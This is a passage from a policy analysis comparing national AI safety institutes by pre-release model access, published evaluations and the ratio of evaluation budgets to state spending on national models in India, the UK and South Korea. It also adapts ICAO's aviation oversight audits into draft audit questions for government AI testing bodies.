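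The institute's budget did not change during this episode. According to The Straits Times, the government announced the extra £120 million on 24 October, almost two weeks after access had returned. Comparing budgets would have missed the episode, and apparently counting agreements would have missed it too.

One way to capture such changes is to calculate the share of important new models that an institute could test before release. Public statements and news reports about this episode name six models between April and October: Mythos Preview, Fable, Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. The institute could test five of the six (83%), all except Mythos 5.1. But this figure is unreliable because ministers like to name successes and journalists tend to report disputes. A proper calculation would start with every model above an agreed level of capability, whether or not anyone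 had written about its testing, and leave out any that the institute received only after release.

### Counting published evaluations

A count of results needs a rule before it starts, or each country will choose the unit that flatters it. The 122 "AI systems" that Eastern Eye mentions in its account of the July experiment, for example, were probably repeated runs of a few models. A workable rule has these parts:

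- Each named model version counts once for each institute, however many reports the institute publishes about it.
- The institute must have published its own result since January 2025. A press interview or a statement that it has tested a model does not count.
- Models that a report includes for comparison count if it gives their results.
- The delay runs from the model's public release to the institute's first report. If the developer did not release the model publicly, the delay runs from its announcement.
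- Each entry lists the risks tested and shows whether the institute's own government paid for the model.

Under this rule, the UK institute has reported on at least six models. The table uses "not found" where the date needed to calculate a delay was unavailable.

| Model | Report | Delay | Risk area | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13 April 2026 | 6 days after announcement | Cyber | No public release |
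| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | Not found | Cyber | Open weights |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | Not found | Cyber | Open weights |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 December 2026 | Not found | Cyber | Safeguards disabled |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 December 2026 | At most three months | Cyber | Before release; safeguards disabled |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 December 2026 | Not found | Cyber | Safeguards disabled |

The count of six is a minimum, and a search of everything the institute published in 2025 would probably raise it. The delay for GPT-6 Astra is a maximum because OpenAI began releasing the model in early September, and any earlier report by the institute would shorten the delay.

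All six entries concern cyber capabilities, although the institute also tests for chemical and biological risks and studies how models influence people. This may reflect what is safe to publish more than what the institute tests. The New York Times, for example, agreed not to name the chatbot that gave the anthrax instructions. A count of named models therefore leaves out that finding, which may be more alarming than any result in the table.

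The US centre has reported on at least seven models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with four American models for comparison. The newest DeepSeek model had already been public for about six weeks.

The similar totals, seven and six, do not show that the two institutes are equally productive. The American total comes from a single report on models that were already public, while the British total includes models that the institute examined before release. The counts are more informative when each entry lists the level of access. The American total is unlikely to grow while the centre publishes nothing.

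We found no qualifying reports for the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France, India or Australia, but some of their institutes may have published results in other languages or in less prominent places. Their entries in a comparison should therefore be left blank, rather than set to zero, until someone has searched each institute's publications.

### Objections to counting access and results

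A count of public reports leaves out secret findings. This affects the US most, because its centre no longer publishes and the June executive order moves more work into classified channels. The count could rank an institute that warns security agencies about serious dangers below one that publishes harmless results.

Governments could reduce this problem by publishing summary information, such as the number of models tested, the risks covered and the level of access, while withholding the details. The US centre's statement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations was a crude version of this. Because an institute publishing such summaries would be reporting on itself, they need an outside check, which legislatures could provide. De Zoete's letter to a parliamentary committee gave the public its clearest official account of the Mythos 5.1 exclusion, and Congress began asking in August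 why the US centre had stopped publishing. For classified work, the Federation of American Scientists suggests using US government-funded research centres, because they have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money.

Short reports can inflate the count. An institute could run one quick test on each of 20 downloadable models and score higher than one that spent months on a single difficult evaluation. Counting models instead of reports would keep institutes from raising their count by splitting one study into several publications, but they could still raise it with shallow tests of many models.

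A minimum standard would help, and it could require each report to describe the task, the number of attempts, the level of access and the main limitations. The UK institute's December report would easily meet it. For example, the institute disclosed that its testers had turned off a Windows security feature because it did not work well on the simulated network, and that the machines lacked recent security updates. Such details help readers judge how far the result applies to real companies. This standard can exclude the least informative reports, but it cannot establish whether a test was good.

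Another objection is that access reflects diplomacy more than skill. The UK institute's testers were no less able in September than in April, and lobbying seems to have helped restore their access. Preston Byrne, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, linked the dispute to Britain's regulation of online speech. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the dispute by calling for mandatory testing.

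This is a good reason to keep access separate from measures of skill, but access should still be counted, because even skilled testers cannot find out much about a model they don't have, whatever the reason they lack it. Some governments without direct access may still get the findings from a partner.

Finally, a state can publish many results on other countries' models and none on its own. All six models in the British table come from American or Chinese developers, which is unsurprising because the UK has no major AI developer and foreign models probably pose the greater danger. But a government that pays for a national model and reports only on foreign ones leaves its citizens without evidence about a system it may use in schools and hospitals.

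The count should therefore have a separate line for national models, showing how many the state has funded and how many its institute has tested and reported on. Governments have less excuse for failing to test and report on these models than on foreign ones. A ministry that funds a model can make access to the weights and permission to publish test results conditions of the grant, without Washington's approval.

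## Setting evaluation budgets against state spending on national models

A government that pays for a national model decides how much to spend on building AI and how much on testing it. The evaluation-to-building ratio is E/M, where E is yearly spending on evaluation and M is yearly spending on national models. A state that spends $5 million a year on evaluation and $100 million a year on national models has a ratio of 5%.

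The main argument for the ratio is that it shows priorities. If a ministry funds models but pays for almost no testing, the ratio will be close to zero, however many principles about safe AI the ministry publishes. The ratio also adjusts for a country's size, much as aviation auditors compare a state's oversight with the air traffic it handles. A small state can't match the UK institute's budget, but it can spend as much on testing relative to building. Because E and M are in the same currency, the ratio also avoids most of the conversion problems of comparing budgets.

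Deciding what to include in state spending on models (M) is difficult because governments rarely have a single budget line for it. They buy chips, collect data, train engineers and take shares in start-ups, and the ratio of evaluation budgets to M can change several-fold depending on which of these an analyst counts.

### India's allocations

India is a good test case because its government has published a breakdown of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to parliament from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, lists 20.46 crore rupees for Safe & Trusted AI, or about 4.1 crore a year (one crore is 10 million). All the budget lines cover the same five years, so the ratios between them are the same whether calculated from totals or yearly averages.

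| What M includes | M (crore rupees) | E/M |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation Centre only | 1,971.37 | 1.04% |
| Innovation Centre and computing | 6,534.73 | 0.31% |
| Whole mission | 10,371.92 | 0.20% |

According to PMIndia, the prime minister's website, the Innovation Centre develops large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and models for particular sectors. The Centre's budget alone understates spending on model-building, because the mission pays for the computing power to train models under a separate heading worth 4,563.36 crore. The budget for the whole mission overstates that spending, because it includes university fellowships and finance for start-ups that may never train a model.

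The middle version is probably the fairest. *India AI Mission*, an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, found that over 85% of the mission's computing subsidies had gone to developers of Indian generative models such as Sarvam and BharatGen. Counting 85% of the computing allocation would make M about 5,850 crore and the ratio 0.35%.

The numerator is weak too, because the safety line funds much more than testing. The ministry had selected eight projects by December 2024. Three of them develop ways to check AI systems: a set of fairness tests, a toolkit for auditing algorithms, and a framework for assessing the risks of language models. The others cover subjects such as privacy and removing information from a trained model. If all eight cost the same, testing would account for three-eighths of the line, and the narrowest ratio would fall from 1.04% to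 0.39%. None of the eight titles mentions cyberattacks or biological weapons. However, India has since announced a safety institute, which may have funding from outside this line.

These are also planned amounts, and India has spent far less than it planned. The government budgeted about Rs 552 crore for the mission for 2024–25, then cut this to Rs 173 crore, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. It spent Rs 19.24 crore, according to Takshashila's figures, which is less than the five-year allocation for safety alone. The government cut the 2025–26 budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore and set aside Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27.

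We found no breakdown of the actual spending, so nobody outside the ministry can calculate the real ratio. If the safety projects had received their planned 4.1 crore in the first year, the whole-mission ratio would have been 21% instead of 0.20%. Takshashila puts subsidies at over 1,100 crore, but the entire mission had spent, or expected to spend, only about 819 crore by March 2026. The subsidy total probably includes money promised for later use.

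### The UK and South Korea

The UK's evaluation budget is now fairly clear. Research plans from the science department (DSIT, 2025) gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. Those four years total £240 million, which explains the figure that press reports quoted without dates. The £66 million on the institute's website is probably the 2025–26 figure. The department warns that its figures are a guide and may not match what it eventually spends.

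The denominator, state spending on national models, is less certain. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the same funding settlement included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, and £2 billion for the government's whole AI plan. The OECD's entry on the *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) describes a mandate that covers computing infrastructure and data as well as models. Dividing £240 million by £500 million gives 48%, but the ratio for models alone is presumably higher.

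The plan also expands public computing twentyfold, at a cost of £1 billion according to TechRound's *UK government launch Sovereign AI Unit*. Adding that sum lowers the ratio to 16%, and counting the whole £2 billion plan lowers it to 12%. A broader definition could add the £1.6 billion that UKRI, the main public research funder, has committed to AI between 2026 and 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The ratio would then be about 7%, though the two totals may overlap. All of these ratios would be higher if the extra £120 million announced in October 2026 falls entirely within these four years.

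South Korea has the opposite problem, with detailed plans for building models but old figures for testing. In 2025 the government gave its AI safety institute 7.21 billion won and set aside another 11.585 billion won for AI safety research, according to ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] 英 정부, AI 보안연구소에 '1천200억원' 쏟았다…한국은?*. The total of about 18.8 billion won (roughly $14 million) is the best available value for E, although it includes research that may have little to do with testing.

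That same year the government began a contest between five companies to build national models, a programme worth 530 billion won (Gülen, *South Korea funds LG Exaone 4.0, SKT A.X for AI sovereignty*, 2025). The 18.8 billion won is 3.5% of that total, or about 11% of the yearly average if the 530 billion won covers three years. It is 0.6% of the government's whole AI budget for 2025, which was 3.3 trillion won before any supplementary budget (김, *AI에 나랏돈 10조…‘집행 성적표’가 관건*, 2026).

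The sums grew much larger in the government's proposal for 2027, which included 5.2 trillion won for home-grown models, according to Seoul Shinmun's *3대 메가프로젝트·AI에 21.3조…李정부 ‘성장 승부수’ 띄운다[2027년 예산안]* (2026). Of this, 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December 2026, and the science ministry's total for AI remained at 9.4 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026) reports that the ministry accounted for 57% of the government's proposed AI spending, so the full proposal was about 16.5 trillion won. Seoul Shinmun's total of 21.3 trillion won also includes semiconductor plants and power lines.

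The table collects these calculations. Its last row assumes that South Korea's funding for testing has not changed since 2025, which is probably wrong. Even if that funding had risen tenfold, the ratio for models and computing would be only 3.6%.

| State and period | Models without computing | Models and computing | Whole AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, five-year plan from 2024 | 1.04% | 0.31% | 0.20% |
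| UK, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | 48–72% | 16–24% | 7–17% |
| South Korea, 2025 | Not separable | 3.5–11% | 0.6% |
| South Korea, 2027 (testing money from 2025) | 1.4% | 0.36% | 0.09–0.20% |

The UK's ratio of evaluation budget to state spending on models and computing is at least 44 times South Korea's for 2027. Much of that gap exists because the UK spends less on models and computing. South Korea plans to spend nearly eight times as much a year on them as the UK, while the UK institute's yearly budget is about six times what South Korea spent on evaluation in 2025.

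The figures for other countries are not sufficient to calculate a proper ratio of evaluation budget to model-building spending. Canada's institute has an average budget of C$10 million a year. That would match India's 1.04% if Canada spent about C$960 million a year on building models, and the UK's 48% if it spent about C$21 million. For Singapore, the EU and Japan, even the yearly testing budget is unclear.

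### Computing time, shares and private money

Much state support for models is given in kind rather than as cash. South Korea lent chips to three of its five teams and bought datasets for them to share, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). Leaving such help out of M would understate the size of programmes that rely on it.

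One solution is to multiply the chip-hours each developer uses by the price of renting similar chips. South Korea set aside 31 billion won to rent 1,000 chips for one team for half a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*. That is about 7,000 won, or $5, per chip-hour.

Start-ups backed by the UK's Sovereign AI Unit can receive up to 1 million free chip-hours on a public supercomputer, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. At the Korean price, this is worth about £4 million. Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) puts the unit's investments at £1 million to £10 million per company, so the free computing may be worth as much as the money. Start-ups asked for more than 67 million chip-hours in three months, according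 to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Those requests would be worth about £260 million, though the unit will presumably grant only some of them. These values are rough because the two countries' chips differ.

When a state buys chips, counting the whole price in one year makes the ratio look much worse that year than the next. Spreading the cost over the chips' useful life is better. If South Korea's 10,000 chips last five years, their 3.9 trillion won price becomes 780 billion won a year. M for 2027 then falls from 5.2 trillion to about 2.1 trillion won, and the ratio rises from 0.36% to 0.9%. Using the rental price instead gives a fairly similar answer, since renting 10,000 chips at the 2025 price would cost 620 billion won a year. Either method is acceptable if an analyst uses it for every country.

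**Scientists often use the same machines as model developers.** The UK's public computing serves researchers as well as companies, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, so a climate model and a language model may run on the same supercomputer. M should include only the share of computing time used to build AI models. If that share were a quarter in the UK, the ratio for models and computing would be 32% instead of 16%. E should likewise include only the share used for evaluation, since the AI Security Institute's testers also use public machines.

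**M should exclude private money.** South Korea's new project to build a model that can compete with the best Chinese open ones requires companies to match the state's 4.7 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). A full match would bring the total to 9.4 trillion won, half of it public. Counting the whole total would halve the ratio even if the government's spending on testing had not changed. The private half should still be recorded separately, because it may pay for a more capable model that needs harder tests.

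The state is also receiving shares for its 4.7 trillion won, and officials hope the public will eventually benefit from the returns. An equity stake should count in full in the year the state pays for it, with any later proceeds recorded separately. Subtracting expected profits would let a ministry shrink M by forecasting high profits. If a company has both public and private owners, only the public investment counts. For example, public institutions supplied 116 billion of the initial 400 billion won invested in South Korea's national AI computing centre, according to Breeze in Flow's *The state is paying for AI*.

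Programme names can also mislead. South Korea plans to spend 70 billion won on an AI security model to respond to cyber threats, according to Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026). The model may help defenders, but the money is for building it and so belongs in M. Moving that money to E would multiply the country's apparent testing budget almost fivefold.

### Where the ratio misleads

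The ratio is undefined when M is zero, so a country that builds no models cannot appear in the ranking, even if it has an excellent institute. Countries with very small programmes can appear, but their scores mean little. A government that spends $1 million on testing and $1 million on models scores 100%, roughly twice the UK's lowest score for models alone, though its testing budget would barely pay for a few specialists.

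A government can also raise its ratio by cutting its model programme. When India reduced the mission's 2025–26 budget from 2,000 to 800 crore, its ratio for the whole mission would have risen from 0.20% to 0.51% without any new testing, if the safety projects kept their planned 4.1 crore. The ratio can also fall because AI spending grows. Money Today reports that South Korea's science ministry proposed to raise its AI spending by 84% in 2027. If the country's testing budget stayed the same, its ratio to the ministry's AI spending would fall by almost half.

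Supporters can reply that a state that expands its programme should also expand testing, which is often true, especially when the new money is meant to produce a much stronger model. But a fall in the ratio could come from either weaker testing or faster building, so E and M should always appear beside it.

The ratio also leaves out private laboratories, which is a larger omission. In the United States, companies pay for most of the work on the strongest models, so federal spending on model-building is a poor measure of how much there is to test. The ratio of evaluation budget to federal model-building spending could be high even if the US centre struggled to examine the models that matter most.

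In *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, compared public funding for safety institutes with private investment in AI. It argued that US spending on safety did not match the country's investment in advancing AI. It also noted that the United States had announced the smallest total for its institute among the countries with published figures, but it described US funding as "middling at best" after converting the totals to yearly amounts. For the comparison, the centre had to assume that the EU's initial budget would last five years.

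Private investment is a poor denominator for a national score, though it is a reasonable sign of how fast an industry is growing. It includes money raised by companies that sell AI products without building models. It also makes a government look more negligent whenever the country's companies raise more money, even if they release the same number of models. American companies' models also create work for testers in other countries. All six models in the British institute's published results came from foreign developers, so neither British public spending nor British private investment would have predicted that workload.

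The cost of testing depends on how many models there are, what they can do and how many kinds of risk the testers examine, rather than on what the models cost to build. For example, a team that adapts a downloaded model may spend little and still produce something that needs thorough testing for cyber and biological risks, while an expensive model that performs badly may need only a quick check.

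In South Korea, the number of state-backed developers will fall while state spending on models rises sharply. The government started its programme with five teams in 2025 and plans to keep only two in 2027, when it will also choose a lead developer for a separate frontier project, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* (2026). Testing may still become more expensive if the new frontier model is as capable as the government hopes, but nothing suggests that the cost will rise in proportion to the price of chips.

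### Estimating how much testing a country needs

An alternative is to estimate what competent testing would cost and compare that with what the government spends:

- Needed spending = fixed cost of a competent team + number of models × cost per model
- Coverage = actual spending ÷ needed spending

The fixed cost covers the staff, secure offices and equipment that an institute needs however many models it tests. The number of models includes national models and any foreign or privately built ones the government has decided it must examine. The cost per model covers what each additional model requires, such as evaluation compute and outside experts.

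Suppose, with invented figures, that a country needs an evaluation team costing $12 million a year and wants to test six models at $1.5 million each, for a total of $21 million. If it spends $14 million, its coverage is 67%. If it also spends $2 billion a year on national models, its evaluation-to-building ratio is 0.7%. Cutting the model programme to $100 million would raise the ratio to 14%, but coverage would stay at 67% if the same six models still needed tests.

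Coverage can overstate how many models a country is able to test. In this example coverage is 67%, but after paying for its team the country has $2 million left, enough to test only one of the six models in full. A government should therefore also publish the money left after fixed costs as a share of the cost of testing every model on the list, which here is $2 million ÷ $9 million, or 22%. A country that spends less than $12 million would have no money for tests, even though its coverage could be above 50%.

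The formula can also allow for differences between models. Suppose three of the six are strong enough to need tests in three risk areas, at $0.8 million per area, and the other three need only a $0.2 million check each. Testing all six costs $7.8 million beyond the fixed cost, so needed spending falls to $19.8 million and coverage rises to 71%. The second figure rises to 26%.

The hardest part is finding real numbers to replace the invented ones. The cost of a single evaluation is uncertain, and coverage depends heavily on it. If each of the original six models cost $3 million to test instead of $1.5 million, coverage would fall from 67% to 47%. Governments could also improve their scores by leaving difficult models off the list, so they should set a rule for choosing models before they set the budget. The rule could, for example, include every state-funded model and every foreign model above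 an agreed level of capability. A range of estimates based on such a rule would be less tidy than the ratio, but a finance ministry could use it to see what a larger budget could buy.

### Fixed shares as a benchmark

Some researchers have instead proposed a fixed share for safety. The best-known proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, calls for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. If the rest pays for building AI, safety spending would be at least half of building spending. The UK's 48% for models alone is close to half, but it doesn't show that the country nearly meets the proposal, because the figure compares one institute with one investment fund and leaves out most British research.

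Applying the share to research budgets gives much larger sums. A third of UKRI's £1.6 billion would be about £133 million a year, more than twice the AI Security Institute's planned budget. According to 김, South Korea's 2026 budget contained 2.9 trillion won for developing AI technology, a third of which would be about 967 billion won. The country's safety institute and safety research together received about a fiftieth of that amount in 2025.

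These gaps do not show how much either government should add to its testing budget, because safety research also includes work on making models easier to control and understand. That work may matter as much as testing, but it does not establish whether a particular model can help an attacker. A government could meet the one-third target by funding universities and still have nobody able to examine a new model. It could also run an excellent testing institute while falling well short of the target, if companies or other countries pay for much of the research.

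A fixed share also ties the testing budget to the research budget instead of the amount of testing required. In the invented example, a competent team costs $12 million a year, and testing six models brings the total to $21 million. A country with an AI research budget of $9 million would set aside $3 million for safety, a quarter of what the team alone costs. A country with a budget of $3 billion would set aside $1 billion, nearly 50 times what it needs to test the same six models.

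## How aviation audits national oversight, and what an AI version would ask

Budgets and ratios show how much a government spends on testing AI models, but not how well its testing system works. Suppose two institutes each have $20 million a year. One has a legal right to test every state-funded model and follows up on each fault until the developer fixes it. The other waits for developers to offer access and never learns whether they fix the faults it reports. Inspectors who visited both institutes would soon see these differences in access and follow-up.

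An audit can also find a weakness before it causes trouble. For example, an auditor who read the UK institute's containment procedure and then watched staff follow it might have noticed the loose supervision behind its July 2026 accident. But audits need skilled inspectors and governments that will let them in.

### Why aviation began auditing governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets international standards for civil aviation. It relies on each state to enforce them by licensing pilots, certifying airlines and inspecting airports. Fatal and non-fatal accidents increased during the late 1980s and 1990s, and growing air traffic threatened to worsen the trend. ICAO responded in 1999 by launching the audits described in its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which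 covers 2022 to 2024.

The auditors examine the government authority responsible for aviation, not airlines or airports. ICAO refers people who want to know whether an airline is safe to travel advice from national or regional authorities. An AI version of the audit would likewise examine the government's evaluation body, and that body would test the models.

At first, the audits covered pilot licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO added accident investigation, air navigation and airports. By January 2025 it had audited 187 states, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic.

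### How an audit works

ICAO divides a state's oversight system into eight critical elements. The table describes them in plain words and gives the average score for each across the 159 states in ICAO's ten-year comparison.

| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
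| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that put the law and international standards into practice | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system | Authorities with clear duties, enough money and enough staff | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications, training and training records | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Current instructions, equipment and safety information for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
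| 6. Licensing | Checks that people and companies meet the rules before they operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections to confirm that they still meet the rules | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolving safety issues | A process for getting faults corrected on time, with penalties if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Elements 1 to 5 concern what a state has set up, and elements 6 to 8 concern whether it puts that machinery to use.

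Auditors assess the elements with protocol questions. Each question belongs to one element and one subject area, such as airworthiness. The edition they used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. The state must prove that it complies. If auditors cannot get enough evidence, they issue a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". For example, a state that says it tracks faults in its airlines needs records of the faults and of what the airlines did about them.

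The state then draws up a corrective action plan to remove the cause of each problem. The mark changes only after the state has resolved every deficiency in the finding and ICAO has verified the evidence. ICAO can send a team to verify it or review documents remotely at its headquarters. It uses remote review mainly for laws, regulations and written procedures, because it can't tell from documents alone whether inspectors do their jobs.

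Some problems are too urgent for this process. ICAO declares a significant safety concern when a state creates an immediate risk to international aviation by letting a company or person keep using an approval without meeting the minimum requirements. ICAO gives every member state the full technical details so that other governments can take any action they think necessary.

ICAO moved to continuous monitoring in 2013. It now gathers information through an online system between audits, and chooses which states to visit based on their past results, air traffic and progress in correcting faults. It can also send a state a mandatory information request. A state that fails to answer properly or on time risks a finding or a significant safety concern.

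Member states can read one another's audit reports and findings in the online system. Information that a state submits about itself stays private unless the state agrees to release it. The public gets less detail, mainly through an interactive page of audit results and a report every three years. On the advice of an expert group, ICAO now also lists postponed and cancelled visits, with the reasons, for member states only.

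### The score and what it hides

ICAO calls a state's overall result its effective implementation score:

Effective implementation score = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose 40 of the 790 questions do not apply to a state because it has no aircraft manufacturer. If auditors mark 525 of the other 750 satisfactory, the state scores 70%. If a manufacturer then opens there and the state cannot yet satisfy any of the 40 questions, its score falls to 66.5%, although its oversight of everything else has not changed.

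All questions carry the same weight, so correcting one finding raises this state's score by 0.13 percentage points, whether it concerns missing training records or uninspected airlines. In a 2019 version of its safety plan, ICAO acknowledged that the questions do not all affect safety equally and that those about documentation affect it less directly. It has since added a separate score for "priority" questions, which are more strongly linked to safety risks, and another for elements 6 to 8.

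These extra scores are useful because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the imaginary state scores 70% overall on its 750 questions. It could satisfy 360 of the 450 questions about what it has set up (80%) but only 165 of the 300 about practice (55%).

The real results follow the same pattern. The world average score rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% at the end of 2024. The weakest elements were resolving safety issues (57.14%), surveillance (63.07%) and qualified staff (63.21%). Average scores rose by 9.6 points over the decade for elements 1 to 5, but by only 3.7 points for elements 6 to 8. Governments apparently find it easier to pass laws and write procedures than to inspect companies and make them fix faults.

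The clearest case is Western and Central Africa, where states average 82.63% for legislation, almost as high as the 84.52% in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region. For resolving safety issues, they average 35.68%, about half the other region's 70.46%. An AI index based on laws and strategies could similarly rate two countries as nearly equal when one is much worse at resolving safety issues.

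### Setting the score against air traffic

An oversight score of 70% may be adequate for a country with a few flights a day and far too low for one with a major international hub. ICAO therefore tried to compare each state's oversight with the amount of flying it had to oversee. This is the closest precedent for comparing a government's evaluation capacity with its model-building.

A 2018 draft of ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Plan* for 2020–2022 called the result a "safety oversight margin":

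Margin = the state's score − the minimum score for its traffic

ICAO calculated the minimum by linear regression, fitting a straight line to the scores and traffic of all its member states. Suppose the minimum is 78% for a busy state and 48% for a quiet one. If the busy state scores 72% and the quiet one 55%, the busy state's margin is −6 points and the quiet state's is +7, despite its much lower score.

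Each state had three margins. The operations margin counted only flights by the state's own airlines, because the state licenses and inspects those companies. The margins for air navigation and for support functions, such as legislation and accident investigation, also counted departures by foreign airlines. An AI version could similarly distinguish the models a state funds, whose terms it can set, from the foreign models its citizens use.

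As the draft acknowledged, the margin was obviously flawed because a state could raise it by losing traffic. If the busy state lost enough flights for its minimum to fall to 70%, its margin would rise from −6 to +2 without any improvement in oversight. The evaluation-to-building ratio has the same problem, because a government can raise it by cutting its model programme.

The draft also set a target for every state to reach a positive margin in all three categories by 2022. That was probably impossible if ICAO planned to recalculate the line from new scores. An ordinary regression line runs through the middle of the data, so the positive and negative gaps cancel out. Unless every state lies exactly on the line, some must fall below it, however good their oversight. All states could meet the target only if ICAO kept the line from an earlier year.

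In the 2019 version of the plan, ICAO replaced the margin with a "safety oversight index". A value of 1 means a state has the minimum capability expected for its number of departures, and the target became an index above 1 in every category by 2022. The index falls if traffic grows while the audit score stays the same. ICAO used the index to decide which states needed help and which were strong enough to help others. The index still relied on a regression across all states, so it may have had the same problem as the margin. ICAO keeps the formula's details in a restricted online system.

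The draft 2026–2028 edition of ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Plan* (2025), prepared for member states' approval, removes the existing targets for oversight capability, including the index target. It replaces them with one target on funding for oversight authorities and two on specific critical elements and subject areas.

The draft explains why the percentage targets were removed. The 2018 draft had called for every state to score 75% by 2022, 85% by 2026 and 95% by 2030, but the world average was still below 69% at the end of 2024. ICAO had heard concerns that high targets with short deadlines were ineffective and discouraged low-scoring states from acting, because those states knew they could not meet them. An AI index that ranked countries by one number could discourage low-scoring countries in the same way.

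### Limits of the aviation audits

The scores come from different years, so a ranking would compare one state's recent performance with another's performance under a previous government. Of the 187 states that ICAO has audited, 28 had received no audit or other visit under continuous monitoring by the end of 2024, so any results for them are more than a decade old. ICAO lists 36 audits from 2022 to 2024, plus six narrower ones and various follow-up visits. At 12 audits a year, auditing all 193 members once would take about 16 years.

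States can also postpone visits. Ten did so between 2022 and 2024, which ICAO describes as a significant increase. A postponement wastes auditors' time and leaves a known priority unexamined until at least the next year's plan. ICAO now wants 120 days' notice. It asks states that give less to repay costs it cannot recover, except in exceptional circumstances. It can also respond by issuing a mandatory information request and, if necessary, a significant safety concern.

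The programme is also short of money and staff. The budget that member states approved in 2022 only partly funds it, and ICAO's secretary general had to find more money. ICAO has too few staff to do the work, so it borrows experts from governments. At the end of 2024, 34 of its 114 listed auditors were 60 or over, and only two were under 40. An AI audit programme would face a different shortage, since few people have tested advanced models.

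Some states prepare more for the audit questions than for the oversight work those questions cover. In air navigation, ICAO found that authorities often wrote guidance for their inspectors that mirrored the audit questions. The guidance should have told inspectors what to check, how to check it and what result to expect. A state with such guidance can show an auditor a document, but its inspectors may be no better at finding faults.

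ICAO publishes its questions in advance for good reasons, including fairness and transparency. Keeping them secret would make it harder for weak states to learn what a good system needs. A better safeguard than secrecy is to ask for evidence that a state can't easily prepare, such as the complete record of an inspection the auditors choose on the day.

Finally, scores can change a lot between audits. Of the 89 cases where ICAO could compare two audits, 50 scores rose, by an average of 20.76 points, and 39 fell or stayed level, with an average drop of 15.34 points. ICAO takes the average net gain of 4.94 points as a sign that audits improve oversight. That may be right, but 44% of the cases showed no gain, and the figures do not show how the same states would have done without audits. Such large changes also suggest that small differences between countries mean little. The figures do not show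 whether higher scores go with fewer accidents.

### Rewriting the eight elements for AI

Most of the elements carry over to government AI evaluation, though some need considerable changes:

1. Legislation: a law or binding contract gives the evaluation body access to the models it has to test.
2. Regulations: written rules specify which models need dangerous-capability evaluations, for which risks and at what stage.
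3. State system: a named body has clear duties, enough money and staff, and protection from the officials who run the national model programme.
4. Qualified staff: testers meet minimum requirements for each risk area and keep their skills up to date.
5. Guidance and tools: testers have written methods, secure facilities, evaluation compute and current information about threats.
6. Licensing: the government releases or deploys a model it has funded only after the body has tested it.
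7. Surveillance: the body tests models again when updates, new tools or new methods of attack could change what they can do.
8. Resolving safety issues: officials follow each serious finding until the developer fixes the fault or a named person accepts the risk.

The sixth element is the hardest to apply to AI. An airline needs a certificate before it can fly passengers, but in most countries an AI company needs no equivalent before it releases a model. Limiting the element to state-funded models makes it workable almost anywhere, because a government can write the requirement into its grants. The same limit helps with the first element, since the UK and the US would both fail if asked whether they have a legal right to test every private model.

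Independence also deserves more attention in an AI audit than it would get if the aviation questions were simply copied over. A ministry that has spent heavily on a national model has a reason to dislike bad test results. Aviation has a similar problem. ICAO notes that supervising air traffic controllers is harder when the regulator and the service that employs the controllers share management. Only 44% of states have set up an independent authority to investigate accidents.

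### Ten draft questions and a worked score

The questions below cover all eight elements, but a full audit would need many more. The evidence should include test records as well as policies, since the aviation results show how far practice can fall short of written policy.

| Question | Element | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can the evaluation body test every state-funded model before release? | 1 | The law or grant contracts, including the access terms for two funded models |
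| 2. Does a written rule determine which models need dangerous-capability evaluations? | 2 | The rule, and a list of the models it included and excluded in the past year |
| 3. Can the body report its findings without approval from those who run the model programme? | 3 | Its founding document, and the drafts and final version of one critical report |
| 4. Does the body have the money and staff its planned tests require? | 3 | Its workload estimate, accounts and list of vacant posts |
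| 5. Do testers meet written requirements for each risk area? | 4 | The requirements, training records and interviews with testers |
| 6. Do testers keep models contained during experiments? | 5 | The procedure, network logs and a demonstration for the auditors |
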